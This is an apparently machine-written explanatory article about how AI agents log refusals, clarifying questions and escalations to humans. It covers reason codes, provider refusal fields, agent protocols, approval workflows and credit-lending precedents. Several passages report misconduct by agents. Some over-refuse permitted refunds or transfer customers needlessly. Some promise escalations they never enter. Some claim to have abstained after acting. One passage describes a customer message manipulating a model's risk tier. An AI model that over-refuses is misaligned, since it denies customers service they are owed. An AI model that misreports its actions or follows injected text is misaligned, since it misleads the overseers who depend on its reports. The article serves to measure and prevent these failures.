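# Refusal, clarification and escalation in AI systems: reason codes and routing to human review

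## What it means to refuse, ask or hand over a task

Instead of carrying out a request, an AI system can decline it (refusal), ask the user a question (clarification) or pass the case to a person (escalation). These options have become more important as companies connect large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to tools that issue refunds, edit records and send messages. Engineers call a model with such tools an agent. A reader can ignore a chatbot's bad answer, but a payment that an agent has sent may be hard to get back. Someone therefore has to decide in advance when the agent should stop and what should happen to the request next.

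Researchers use *abstention* as the umbrella term. In their survey *Know Your Limits*, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) define it as the refusal to answer a query. A model may abstain because of the query (it is ambiguous, or nobody could answer it), its own limits (it does not know enough) or human values (an answer would endanger someone's safety or privacy). They count a reply that declines and then guesses anyway as a partial abstention. That definition suits a system that only talks, but for agents, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTABSTAIN*, widen it to refusing, asking for clarification, or otherwise withholding a critical action when going ahead would be wrong, harmful or unjustified by the evidence. Escalation is also a form of abstention.

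People who run a service need separate terms for refusing, asking and escalating, rather than one umbrella term, because each response leaves different work for different people. An *outcome* is the recorded way a request ended or paused: completed, partly completed, refused, waiting for an answer, or escalated. A *refusal* declines all or part of the request, and the user then needs a reason and perhaps an alternative. A *clarification request* is a question that the user must answer before the system can do the task properly. *Escalation* passes a decision to a person with the authority or knowledge to make it, and the task cannot continue until that person decides. Some software already makes part of this distinction. In Google Cloud's list of task states, for example, "rejected" ends a task, while "input required" only interrupts it.

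### A support agent with a $100 limit

An online shop might let its customer-service agent refund up to $100 on its own and have a manager decide on anything larger. Four logged-in customers write in. One wants $40 back for a lamp that arrived broken and gives the order number. Another wants a refund for "the thing I bought last month" and gives no order number. A third asks for a different customer's home address, and a fourth wants $400 back for a faulty sofa.

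| Request | Outcome | Reason | Where the case goes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 refund with order number | Completed | Within policy and limit | Nowhere; the case closes |
| Refund with no order number | Waiting for an answer | Order not identified | Back to the customer, with a question |
| Another customer's address | Refused | Someone else's personal data | Back to the customer, with the reason |
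| $400 refund | Escalated | Amount above the agent's limit | To a manager who can approve it |

An overcautious agent can get even a simple request like the $40 refund wrong. Declining it would be an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a request that the system's own policy allows. Sending it to a manager would also be a mistake. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) treats transferring a customer as an agent error if the agent could have completed or refused the request itself. In one of its examples, the agent explains why it cannot move a refund to a gift card, the customer objects once, and the agent transfers the conversation to a human.

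Whether to ask about the missing order number depends on what the agent can look up. If the account shows a single purchase from last month, the agent can find the number, and asking would only waste the customer's time. If it shows three, only the customer knows which one they mean. *JarvisBench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that work between people and agents, uses much the same test to choose its tasks. The missing information must be a decision that belongs to the user, such as a preference or an authorization, and not a fact that the agent should retrieve or compute.

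The agent should refuse to disclose someone else's address, because no answer from the customer would make the disclosure proper. A manager doesn't need to review the request, since the policy already forbids it. *τ²-Bench* (2025), which tests agents on simulated customer service, has a similar rule that its retail agent must deny any request for a task that concerns another user. The agent can still offer an alternative when it refuses. If the customer wants the address because a parcel went to the wrong house, for example, the agent can offer to have the shop arrange the collection.

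In the sofa case, the shop may well owe the customer the money. The agent lacks only the authority to pay it, so a refusal would be wrong. *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) includes a close parallel, in which a support agent with a $500 limit receives a request for an $899 refund. That agent correctly opened a ticket for a billing administrator, but it also told the customer that the administrator would process the refund within one business day, even though the decision was now the administrator's to make.

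Real requests are often mixed. A customer who asks for the $40 and the address in one message should get the money but be refused the address, and the outcome is then "partly completed". The right outcome depends on the company's policy as much as on the request. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) includes 132 customer-service cases with a written policy. In 34 of them the agent must escalate, in 10 it must verify the customer's identity before acting, and in 71 it must approve or refuse by rule. In 68 of those 71, the policy also lets the agent offer to pass a refused case to a manager, and after a correct refusal the benchmark accepts either closing the case or entering the escalation.

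### What happened, why, and where the case goes

People who build and study these systems often conflate the outcome, the reason and the route. The outcome is what happened. A *reason code* is a value from a fixed list that records why it happened, in a form software can read, such as "amount above limit". *Routing* is the rule that determines where the case goes next: back to the user, to another model, or to a reviewer.

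The action, the reason for it and where the case goes next can each vary independently. The agent might decline a $40 refund because the return window has closed, or because the payment system is down. Both are refusals, but in the second case the customer should try again tomorrow. A case with the reason "amount above limit" might go to a shift manager by day and into a queue at night. Some systems send a declined request to a second model, called a *fallback model*, which can handle a harmless request that the first model misread. It can't approve the $400 refund, because it has no more authority than the first model.

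A good reason code narrows the choice of route. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes three gaps that should make an agent pause, each with its own remedy. If there is a specification gap, such as the missing order number, the agent should ask for the missing item. A verification gap arises when the agent cannot confirm something, such as whether a refund went through. It should then make one limited check and hand the case over if the check fails. An authority gap arises when the next step would create a commitment that nobody has explicitly approved, in which case the agent should request approval or hand the case over. The scheme covers only tasks that can resume once the gap closes, so it does not cover the request for an address.

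Because of the authority gap, it also matters who gives approval. An *approval prompt* is a message that pauses an agent until a person allows or denies a proposed action. If an agent is about to delete a user's own files, the user can answer the prompt. But the customer who wants $400 of the shop's money can't approve the payment, so that prompt has to go to the manager. A manager who sees hundreds of prompts may start clicking "allow" without reading them. This loss of attention as the number of prompts grows is called *approval fatigue*. How often cases reach a person is therefore separate from how well that person judges them.

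The reason recorded for a refusal may also differ from its cause. Many systems run a *classifier*, a separate model that labels a request or action, for example as allowed or disallowed. Suppose a classifier blocks the address request because of a stray word, and the main model then writes a polite reply that gives privacy as the reason. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately code what a response delivers, the rationale it offers, and how it words the refusal. They judge the action by what the response contains, because models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply, or do the reverse. The rationales they code are still stated reasons. To find the cause, someone would have to change one component, such as the classifier, and run the request again.

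### Refusals that vanish from the log

Suppose the shop's agent politely but wrongly declines 30 out of 1,000 small refunds, and the log records every reply as a normal answer. The shop's figures then show 1,000 requests handled. Nobody can count the 30 errors from the log, and no reviewer has a reason to open those conversations and correct them. The shop could run a classifier over old replies to find the refusals, but *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) reports that open-source tools for detecting refusals perform significantly worse than proprietary models.

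When a refusal is logged as a technical error, software may retry the request, engineers look for a fault that does not exist, and the customer learns neither the reason nor the alternative. Research data can also miss refusals recorded as errors. In the study by Li and colleagues, 2% of requests returned errors showing that a safety filter had blocked them. The researchers regard such an error as in some ways the barest possible refusal, but they left these cases out of the rest of the analysis because their coding scheme did not cover them. Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues (2026), in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon*, grouped refusals to start a task with format failures and provider errors as "unanswered". They left that group, 33 of 2,337 runs, out of their violation rates, and acknowledge that this favors a model that refuses to start a hard task. Both studies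 excluded few cases, but those cases are probably not a random sample, since filters block the requests where refusals matter most.

Scoring agents by results alone can also hide a refusal. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-Bench. In some of those tasks the right result is an unchanged database, which an agent can achieve by correctly refusing or by never starting. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian make the same point about live systems, where a justified pause and a crash look alike from outside. They want every pause to leave a record of the time, the blocked tool, the unmet condition, the user's message, the recovery step and its result.

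Escalations can also go missing, and the customer may not find out for days. In one task that Sadon and colleagues built, a customer demands a refund far above the small credit that the agent may offer, and larger refunds need approval from Finance. One wrong reply is to claim that the agent has passed the request to Finance. *PersonaChatBench* counts only what the agent executed, so an escalation that the agent promises but never enters leaves the case incomplete. *SCOPE* (2026) uses a looser test based only on the reply. A live transfer or a support ticket counts as an escalation, but a phone number does not. A statement that a human will be in touch also counts, so an empty promise can pass. The test separately checks whether an escalation was warranted, using the whole conversation.

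Checking only the agent's actions would miss other failures. Liu and colleagues checked both the actions and the final message in runs where the agent should have abstained. In 17.8% of those runs, the agent held back without telling the user. In 2.6%, it took the action or delivered the requested result, then claimed to have abstained.

### Measuring errors, confidence and agreement

In this subject, a *false positive* is a harmless case that the system stops, such as the declined $40 refund. A *false negative* is a harmful case that it lets through, such as the address handed over. These meanings are easy to reverse. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, discussing a check on whether the user has approved an action, use "false positive" once for an approval that the check wrongly detects and once for a real approval that it wrongly rejects. Anyone reporting a rate needs to define "positive".

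*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. If a system is 80% sure in each of 100 cases and right in 80 of them, it is calibrated at that level. Calibration matters because a system hands a case to a person when its estimated probability of being right falls below a cutoff, the *escalation threshold*. An average can conceal poor calibration. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred from one model's escalation behavior that it estimated its own accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%. In individual conditions, however, its estimates ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. A shop using that model would pass easy cases to its manager and keep some of the hard ones.

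*Kappa*, written κ, measures how far two people or systems agree when they label the same cases, after allowing for chance. With observed agreement p₀ and chance agreement pₑ,

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Kappa (κ) corrects agreement for chance. If two reviewers agree on 90% of cases and chance alone would give 80%, κ is 0.5. The correction matters most for rare labels. Li and colleagues compared a model's labels with human ones on 77 refusals. The labels agreed 96.1% of the time both on whether the refusal offered an alternative or changed the topic and on whether it opened with an explanation. Kappa was 0.917 for the first label but only 0.552 for the second, because few refusals open with an explanation, and two labelers who nearly always answer "no" will agree most of the time whatever their skill. Chance agreement on the second label works out to about 91%.

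### What different evidence can show

Technical specifications define which outcomes and reasons a system can record, but they don't show whether it records them correctly. Lenders and content moderators have used reason codes for years, but for purposes other than steering an agent. Decision theory gives the best rule when costs and probabilities are known, but someone still has to estimate both.

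Testing models on the same cases, with known right outcomes, allows a fair comparison, but the results apply only to those cases. *PersonaChatBench* kept the cases and customer types that had made a difference in a pilot run, so its scores do not describe customer service in general. Such tests also measure only the model's output. Li and colleagues can count how often refusals contain moral criticism, but they did not ask whether readers felt shamed by it. Experiments with people can answer that, as long as the participants care about the outcome roughly as much as a customer who is out $400. Records from deployed systems involve real customers, but include only the cases that the logging captured. If the agent gives out the address and the log shows a completed request, the manager who reviews exceptions will never see it.

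## How current systems record refusals, questions and hand-overs

A company that builds an agent on someone else's model gets part of its log from the model's provider and from the protocols that connect agents to tools and to each other. The provider reports when its safety filters stop a request, and the protocols have standard ways to mark a task as waiting or rejected. Neither covers the company's own rules, such as a shop's $100 limit on refunds, so the company has to record those outcomes itself.

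### Anthropic's refusal response

Several of Anthropic's recent Claude models run with safety classifiers that can decline a request. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a declined request returns the same success status code (200) as an ordinary answer. Monitoring software that counts only errors will therefore miss refusals. The `stop_reason` field, which records why the model stopped writing, has the value `refusal` when a request is declined.

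Another field, `stop_details`, holds the reason. Its `category` serves as the reason code and has five named values, each for a policy area that can trigger the classifier. Its `explanation` gives a readable sentence, for example that the request could enable cyber harm. The wording of the explanation can change, so Anthropic tells developers to display it but not to parse it with software.

| Category | What the request could involve | Billed if declined before any output |
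|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploits or other cyber harm | No |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with building competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to print its internal reasoning | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Any other area of the usage policy | No |

For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that harmless work can also trigger a refusal. Not all of the categories concern danger to the public; `frontier_llm`, for example, enforces a commercial term. A `reasoning_extraction` refusal usually comes from the developer's own instructions, such as a template that has the model fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, and the developer can fix it by changing the template.

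When a refusal fits no named category, the category and explanation fields are both null (empty). Anthropic describes this null as permanent, not a gap it will fill later. A program that detects refusals by looking for a category will miss these cases, so Anthropic recommends checking `stop_reason` instead.

Anthropic charges for refusals in the `bio`, `frontier_llm` and `reasoning_extraction` categories even when the model wrote nothing. This is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, since someone who sends thousands of variants of a forbidden request has to pay for each one. Anthropic bills these categories because it measured low volumes of false positives in them as of September 2026, so few customers should pay for a mistaken refusal. However, it doesn't publish the share of refusals that are mistaken, which could be high even when the volume is low. For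 example, a category that produced only 100 refusals a day could be wrong in 60 of them. When a classifier in any category cuts off an answer midway, the customer pays for the input and the output so far, and should discard the unfinished text.

### Refusals without a category

Classifiers are only one source of refusals. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* also lists validation failures, which come back as errors with status code 400, the web's usual code for a faulty request. These include failed copyright checks, so a block that depends on what the user asked for can look like a technical fault. When the model itself declines, it writes the refusal as ordinary text, so the response looks to software like any other answer.

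The shop will mostly see refusals that the model writes itself. Anthropic's categories describe Anthropic's policies, and none fits a request for another customer's address or for a return after the window has closed. The shop could have the agent close every case through a tool that requires an outcome and a reason from the shop's own list. Every refusal would then have a code, but the model may have declined for a different reason than the one it selected.

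Even one company's products can record refusals differently. When developers send Anthropic requests in batches, a refused request comes back as "succeeded", so they have to check `stop_reason` or `stop_details` in the result to find the refusal. In Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic runs the agent, a refused turn can end with the usual `end_turn`, or it can lack `stop_details`, so developers have to check both `stop_reason` and `stop_details` and treat the turn as refused if either shows a refusal.

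### Trying a second model

Another Claude model can often answer a request that the first one's classifier declined. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to what that model can do, so a less capable model may answer a request that a stronger one declines. If a developer sets the `fallbacks` option to `default`, the API sends the same request, within the same call, to the model Anthropic recommends for that category of refusal. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for `reasoning_extraction`, so the refusal stands. Developers can instead name up to three models, which the API tries in order.

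Only a classifier's refusal triggers the switch to the fallback model, so if the first model is overloaded, the developer gets an overload error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the first model's refusal and the name of a model to try directly. Refusals can therefore rise when capacity is short, even if users' requests haven't changed.

In Anthropic's example of a handover, Claude Fable 5 declines a request in the `cyber` category and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it. The response's `model` field names Opus. A `fallback` block in the content records which model declined, which one took over, and the refusal category. A separate list has an entry for each attempt, with 535 input tokens and no output tokens for Fable, and 412 input and 264 output tokens for Opus. The user gets one answer, so the outcome is "completed", but the refusal is still in the log. Developers care about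 being able to see these handovers, and hidden fallbacks led to a dispute in June 2026.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later turns in the conversation straight to the model that answered. Those turns contain no `fallback` block, because no model declined them. Anthropic advises counting refusals and fallback answers separately and raising an alert when the two counts diverge, but these later turns can hide a gap. Suppose classifiers decline 20 requests and the fallback model answers 15. Five later turns in those conversations would bring the number of fallback answers to 20, so the counts would match even though five users got no answer. Matching each refusal to its own answer would avoid the problem.

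The record may also be incomplete. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* documents how Inspect, the testing software of the UK's AI Security Institute, handles these responses. It states that a fallback model's answer does not include the category of the refusal before it, but Anthropic's example shows the category in the `fallback` block. One of the two documents is probably out of date, so a team that depends on the field should check a real response first. Without the category, Inspect cannot determine which refusals Anthropic billed, so it underestimates spending.

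An agent that delegates work needs the `fallbacks` option set in more than one place. If one of its tools calls a model, the option does not carry over to that call, and a refusal there can stop the task even though the developer believes a fallback is in place.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI records refusal information in several places. Its message format has a `refusal` field that holds the text of a model's refusal but no category. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes an error with the code `cyber_policy` for the company's specialized cybersecurity models. Error-rate monitoring will detect this code but not Anthropic's `cyber` refusals, which are not returned as errors.

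The error can apply to a person's access as well as to a single request. OpenAI monitors suspicious activity over time and may suspend access once that activity passes a threshold. If a customer gives each of its users a unique label, called a `safety_identifier`, OpenAI can suspend only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Without these labels, it may suspend the whole organization, so one analyst's activity at a security firm could lock out all the others. The suspension lasts seven days, and a customer who thinks it is wrong can ask OpenAI's support staff to lift it sooner.

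For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, a single suspicious request can also return `cyber_policy`. The same code can therefore mean either that a request was blocked or that the account is suspended. A developer might get a blocked request accepted by making its legitimate purpose clearer, but rewording a request will not lift a suspension.

OpenAI offers a moderation model that scores text from 0 to 1 in 13 categories, such as harassment and self-harm. The company suggests using the scores for logging, routing and human review queues, and warns against using them to block text automatically. A refusal can be flagged because it discusses the harmful content that was requested, so a reviewer whose queue contains all flagged text will read many correct refusals. If moderation fails, the response contains an error instead of scores, and software that treats missing scores as harmless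 would let the text through.

Google Cloud's *Safety and content filters* lists a `blockReason` for blocked prompts and a `finishReason` for answers. The finish reasons include `SAFETY` (a harm filter that the developer can adjust), `PROHIBITED_CONTENT` (usually child sexual abuse material), `SPII` (sensitive personal information) and `RECITATION` (possible copying from a source). The same list includes `STOP`, for a normal ending, and `MAX_TOKENS`, for the length limit. As with Anthropic, a blocked request returns status code 200, according to a reply in the thread *FinishReason* on Google's developer forum. `SPII` is the closest match for the shop's address request, although Google's filter might not count a home address as sensitive. If the model declines in its own words, the code is presumably `STOP`, because the answer ends normally.

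Google's format can include scores as well as a category, so a reviewer can see how close the decision was. In its example of an answer blocked as dangerous content, the filter put the probability of harm at 0.95 and the severity at 0.43, and the response also includes scores for hate speech, harassment and sexual content. Developers choose the level at which the filter blocks, so a `SAFETY` code is hard to interpret unless the log also records that level. From Gemini 2.5 Flash on, the adjustable filters are off by default and return no scores. Another setting returns scores without blocking, but Google restricts who may use it.

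### When an analyst knows only one provider's code

Anyone who compares models from several companies has to translate these codes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested 25 models as judges of other texts and listed each provider's code for a refusal: `refusal` for Anthropic, `content_filter` for services that follow OpenAI's format, and `SAFETY` or `RECITATION` for Google. A program that checked for only one of these codes would report a refusal rate of zero for every other provider and count the refusals it missed as some other kind of failure.

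Counting refusals as format errors can greatly overstate how often a model fails to follow the answer format. The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 1,000 times which of two passages from a COVID-19 research collection was more relevant to a query. It gave 583 verdicts, 249 flagged refusals and 168 answers in a form that the program could not read. Counting the refusals and unreadable answers together gives a format error rate of 41.7%. Leaving out the refusals, the rate is 168 out of 751, or 22.4%. A developer who relied on the higher figure would try to fix the format instructions, which cannot help with refusals.

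Refusals can also distort a comparison between models. On the same prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did, so the three models gave verdicts on different sets of cases. *JudgeSense* measures how often a judge gives the same verdict when the question is worded differently. Because some of Sonnet's verdicts were missing, its share could be anywhere between 0.486 and 0.746. If the wording of a question affects whether the model refuses, leaving out refusals removes part of the effect being studied.

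Bellibatlu and colleagues count a refusal only if the provider flagged it. If a model declined in its own words, their program would record the reply as an unreadable answer, so some of the 168 unreadable answers may be refusals.

Inspect avoids part of the translation problem by mapping Anthropic's `refusal` to `content_filter`. But by default it treats a refusal like any other model output and scores the task, typically at zero. UK AISI acknowledges that refusals then can't be distinguished from genuine failures by score alone. A separate option makes a refusal stop the test case with an error that includes the category. The first error ends the whole test unless testers change a second setting.

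### Asking the user, another agent or a manager

Provider codes cover refusals. For questions, many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. Model Context Protocol (2026) describes how a tool can ask for a confirmation or a missing detail during a call. The server that runs the tool returns a result of type `input_required` with its questions. The user's software displays them and resends the original call with the answers attached, so no connection has to stay open while the user thinks. In the shop, a tool that looks up orders could find three purchases from last month and return all three for the customer to choose from. A server may ask only while it is processing a request that the user or the user's agent started. Before July 2026, this rule was only a recommendation (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

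When a server requests information through Model Context Protocol, the user can accept, decline or cancel. The protocol distinguishes declining from cancelling so that the server can offer an alternative after a "decline" and ask again later after a "cancel". "Cancel" covers several events, including pressing Escape and a page failing to load. None of the three replies includes a reason code, so the server would receive the same "decline" from a customer who distrusts the form and from one who has lost the order number.

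"Accept" can also mislead. For passwords and payments, the server sends the user to a separate web page, and "accept" means only that the user agreed to open it. A log that counts this as an answer will include unfinished payments. The server must also check that the person who opens the page is the one whose request led to it, so that one user can't trick another into granting access. MCP's questions therefore go to the user, and it has no standard way to ask the shop's manager about the $400 refund.

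Agent2Agent, a protocol with which agents pass tasks to one another, comes closer. If the shop's agent hands refunds to a payment company's agent, the second agent reports a state for each task. Google Cloud's *REST Resource* defines `failed` as ending with an error and `rejected` as the agent's decision not to perform the task, so refusals stay out of the error count. In a software library for the protocol, HexDocs' *A2A.Task.Status* lists a state, a timestamp and an optional message, but no separate field for a reason. Companies can put a reason code in the free-form metadata that Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists for messages, but sender and receiver have to agree on what the code means.

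Agent2Agent also has a state for missing permission, `auth required`, which the Agentic AI Foundation lists with `rejected` among the additions in version 1.0. Agents can pass the request for permission back through a chain until it reaches a person who can decide. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) notes that the specification deliberately leaves open what the permission covers, how long it lasts and how someone can revoke it. AGNTCY offers identity software to fill that gap, so it has an interest in stressing it. The gap still matters for the shop, because a manager who approves the sofa refund has not agreed to every $400 refund that afternoon.

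Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, publishes more specific advice on approvals. *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and by how easily someone can undo them. An agent takes "autonomous" actions alone, takes "notify" actions and tells an operator, and waits for a person before any "approve" action. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* sets a different baseline, in which agents read data freely, one reviewer approves low-risk changes, and financial transactions need stricter approval. Under that baseline, even the $40 refund for the lamp would wait for a manager, unless the shop set its own policy.

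AWS advises against letting a language model assign the risk tier if it reads the same untrusted text as the agent, because a customer could write a message that leads the model to mark a $400 refund as low-risk. Fixed rules should assign the tier, and a model's assessment can count only if those rules check it. AWS also allows standing approvals for routine operations, so that reviewers don't have to approve the same thing repeatedly. It says each approval should be tied to a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. A standing approval for "all refunds", with no limit on the amount, would remove human review from every refund decision.

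The reviewer should receive a description of the action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the task. If nobody answers in time, the system should send the case to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, usually blocking the action. OpenAI likewise recommends blocking sensitive cybersecurity actions when no review is available. Blocking a $400 refund protects the shop's money but leaves the customer without money the shop may owe, so a timeout should also alert someone else.

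AWS recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the times of the request and the reply, the operation, the decision, the rationale and any escalation. It warns that its workflow software does not capture all of this. The software records that it received a "success" or "failure" signal, and the separate application the manager uses to respond has to add who decided and why. AWS does not suggest a list of reason codes for the agent or the reviewer. Its guidance also includes no measurements, so it shows what an experienced vendor considers good practice but not how well reviewers perform when they follow it.

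### A full record for the $400 refund

With these pieces the shop can write down the whole escalation. The names and times are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and time | Case 20418, Tuesday, 14:02 |
| Outcome | Escalated |
| Reason code | `AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT`, from version 3 of the code list |
| Triggered by | Refund-limit rule in the payment system |
| Policy version | Refund policy 12: the agent may pay up to $100 |
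| Blocked action | Refund $400 to the original card for order 7731 |
| Evidence | Order record, customer's message, two photos of the sofa, agent's summary |
| Message to the customer | A manager will decide by Wednesday, 14:00 |
| Sent to | Shift managers' queue |
| Deadline | Wednesday, 14:00 |
| Default on timeout | No payment; the case moves to the store manager and the customer gets a notice |
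| Reviewer | Manager 07; opened the case at 16:30, decided at 16:41 |
| Decision | Approved for this refund only; expires after 24 hours |
| Reviewer's reason | `FAULT_CONFIRMED`, with a note: "Frame cracked in both photos" |
| Result | Payment sent at 16:42 |

The fields for the reviewer, the times and the decision follow AWS's advice. The blocked action and the message to the customer also appear in the list Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose for every pause. The policy version, the reviewer's reason code and the limits on the approval come from none of these documents and are a synthesis.

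The "Triggered by" field shows whether the reason code can be treated as the cause. Here a rule in the payment system compared $400 with $100 and stopped the payment, so the code describes what happened. If the agent had chosen to escalate before it tried to pay, the entry would be "agent", and `AMOUNT_ABOVE_LIMIT` would be the agent's own explanation, which might be wrong if the agent was really reacting to the customer's angry tone. An analyst who wants to know whether the limit is too low should start with the cases that the rule stopped.

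Recording the policy version lets later readers judge an escalation by the rules in force at the time. If the shop raises the limit to $500 in January, a December escalation over $400 will look like a mistake to anyone who does not know the old limit. The evidence field should hold exactly what the manager saw. AWS suggests storing this material before notifying the reviewer, and giving access through the approval system or a link that soon expires. This also keeps customers' photos and messages out of ordinary emails.

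The manager's reason needs its own code because the agent's code records only why the case reached the manager. Suppose managers approve 95 of 100 such refunds, and 90 of those approvals have the code `FAULT_CONFIRMED`. The shop might then let the agent pay larger refunds when the photos show damage. If the log recorded only "approved", someone would have to read 95 notes to find this pattern. Review times are also useful, since an approval three seconds after opening the case would suggest that nobody looked at the photos. Manager 07 spent 11 minutes on the case, though a long review can still be a poor one.

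If the deadline passes, the log should record a timeout and leave the decision empty. Recording "denied" would suggest that a manager had judged the claim, and would inflate the managers' refusal rate on busy days. The shop should also add each new event to the record without overwriting earlier ones. The case starts as "escalated" and ends as "completed", so a log that keeps only the last outcome will make it look as if the agent paid $400 on its own.

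### Rules for reason codes

The law requires lenders to give reasons, and they have used lists of codes for far longer than AI companies have. AI providers' documentation describes particular lists but does not explain how to write a good one. The rules that follow are inferred from the strengths and faults of those lists.

A code should stand for one cause. OpenAI's `cyber_policy` and MCP's "cancel" each combine causes that need different responses, so the person who reads the log has to investigate before acting. The shop would make the same mistake if it used `REFUND_NOT_POSSIBLE` for both a closed return window and a payment system that is down. One case can still have several causes, such as when a customer asks for $400 for an order that belongs to someone else. Inspect's documentation lists a field for all the categories that set off a refusal, and the shop could likewise record one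 main code and a list of the others. The main code should be for the cause that no approval could fix, here that the order belongs to someone else, because otherwise the case would go to a manager who can only refuse it. The full set of codes need not be long, since Liu and colleagues cover their test cases with eight triggers for abstention.

The cause should also be recorded separately from the destination. A code such as `SENT_TO_MANAGER` records where a case went but not why, and it is wrong at night, when the same case goes into a queue. Anthropic's `fallback` block puts the category of the refusal in one field and the next model in another. If Anthropic later recommends a different model for `cyber` refusals, customers can still compare the number of such refusals before and after the change. In the shop, a separate routing table would link each code to its destination.

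Lists of reason codes change, so every record needs the version of the list that was in force. Google Cloud's *Vertex AI V1 API* had five reasons for a blocked prompt in version 1.12.0 of one software library. By version 1.25.0, the list also included `MODEL_ARMOR`, named after a Google service that screens prompts. Software written for the old list needs a way to handle values that aren't on it. Changes to the list can also mislead analysts. If the shop splits `POLICY_EXCEPTION` into two new codes in March, the count for the old code will drop to zero even if customers keep asking for the same things. A retired code should never be reused with a new meaning, because old and new cases would be counted together. Scores need the same care. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading its moderation model and warns that rules based on its scores may need recalibration.

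Every list also needs an "other" code, and someone has to monitor it. Without one, the agent will force unusual cases into the nearest code and make that code's counts unreliable. Google uses `OTHER` for all remaining reasons to block a prompt, and notes in the description that the API does not support every language. A shop with many Polish customers might therefore find that some of its prompts were blocked because of language rather than safety, but only if someone opens those cases. Anthropic uses `general_harms` for the rest of its usage policy and null for a refusal that fits no named category. The shop should likewise keep "other" separate from an empty field, because an empty field may mean that the logging failed. If "other" rises from 2% to 9% of escalations in a week, someone should read a sample of the cases and add a code for any cause that many of them share.

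## What reason codes have done in credit and content moderation

US lenders have long had to tell rejected applicants why. Since September 2023, the largest online platforms in the European Union have had to file a coded reason each time they restrict a post, a product listing or an account. These reasons go into a public database, and researchers have analyzed hundreds of millions of them. Outsiders rarely see lenders' reasons in bulk because lenders send them to individual applicants.

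### Specific reasons for a denied loan

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending. A lender that turns down an application must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant of the right to receive them. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* quotes text that bars the lender from simply citing its "internal standards or policies" or reporting that the applicant's score was too low.

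The official comment on the rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, is *Comment for 1002.9*. It requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. If the age of an applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to say so, even if the connection to repaying a loan isn't obvious. But the lender can write "length of residence" without explaining that the applicant moved too recently. The CFPB doesn't set a number of reasons, though it considers more than four unlikely to help.

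A lender that uses a scorecard, which awards points for each factor, can calculate its reasons for denying an applicant. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods. One compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average among applicants who just passed, and the other with the average among all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons.

| Factor | Applicant | Average, just passed | Shortfall | Average, all applicants | Shortfall |
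|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past payments | 20 | 45 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 28 | 18 | 26 | 16 |
| Income | 30 | 40 | 10 | 52 | 22 |
| Time in current job | 25 | 27 | 2 | 30 | 5 |

Both methods rank past payments first, but one ranks length of residence second and the other ranks income second. A lender that gives two reasons could therefore send this applicant a different letter depending on which method it uses. The applicant might ask for a smaller loan if the letter lists income, but can only wait if it lists length of residence.

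Many lenders combine a score with human judgment. When they deny a loan, the reasons they give must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the applicant passes the score but a loan officer denies the loan, the reasons must be the ones the officer considered. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and the officer then denies the loan, the lender must give reasons from both stages.

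### The checklist and the withdrawn circulars

Regulation B includes a sample notice, Form C-1, with boxes for common reasons such as insufficient income or bankruptcy and a line for anything else. The copy of the regulation on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on August 24, 2026, still states that "proper use" of the form satisfies the duty to give reasons. Ticking the box closest to the real reason does not count as proper use. In the regulation's example, a lender that considers only bank references and rejects someone for lacking them has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than a more general reason about credit references.

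The CFPB applied these rules to algorithms in two circulars, which explain how it reads existing law. In the 2022 circular, it said that a lender may not use a model that is too complex for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons. FedFin, a consultancy, complained that the CFPB had made a sweeping rule without public comment and held lenders responsible even for models they did not control. In the 2023 circular, the CFPB added that lenders may not rely on the sample checklist when its boxes do not match the factors the model used.

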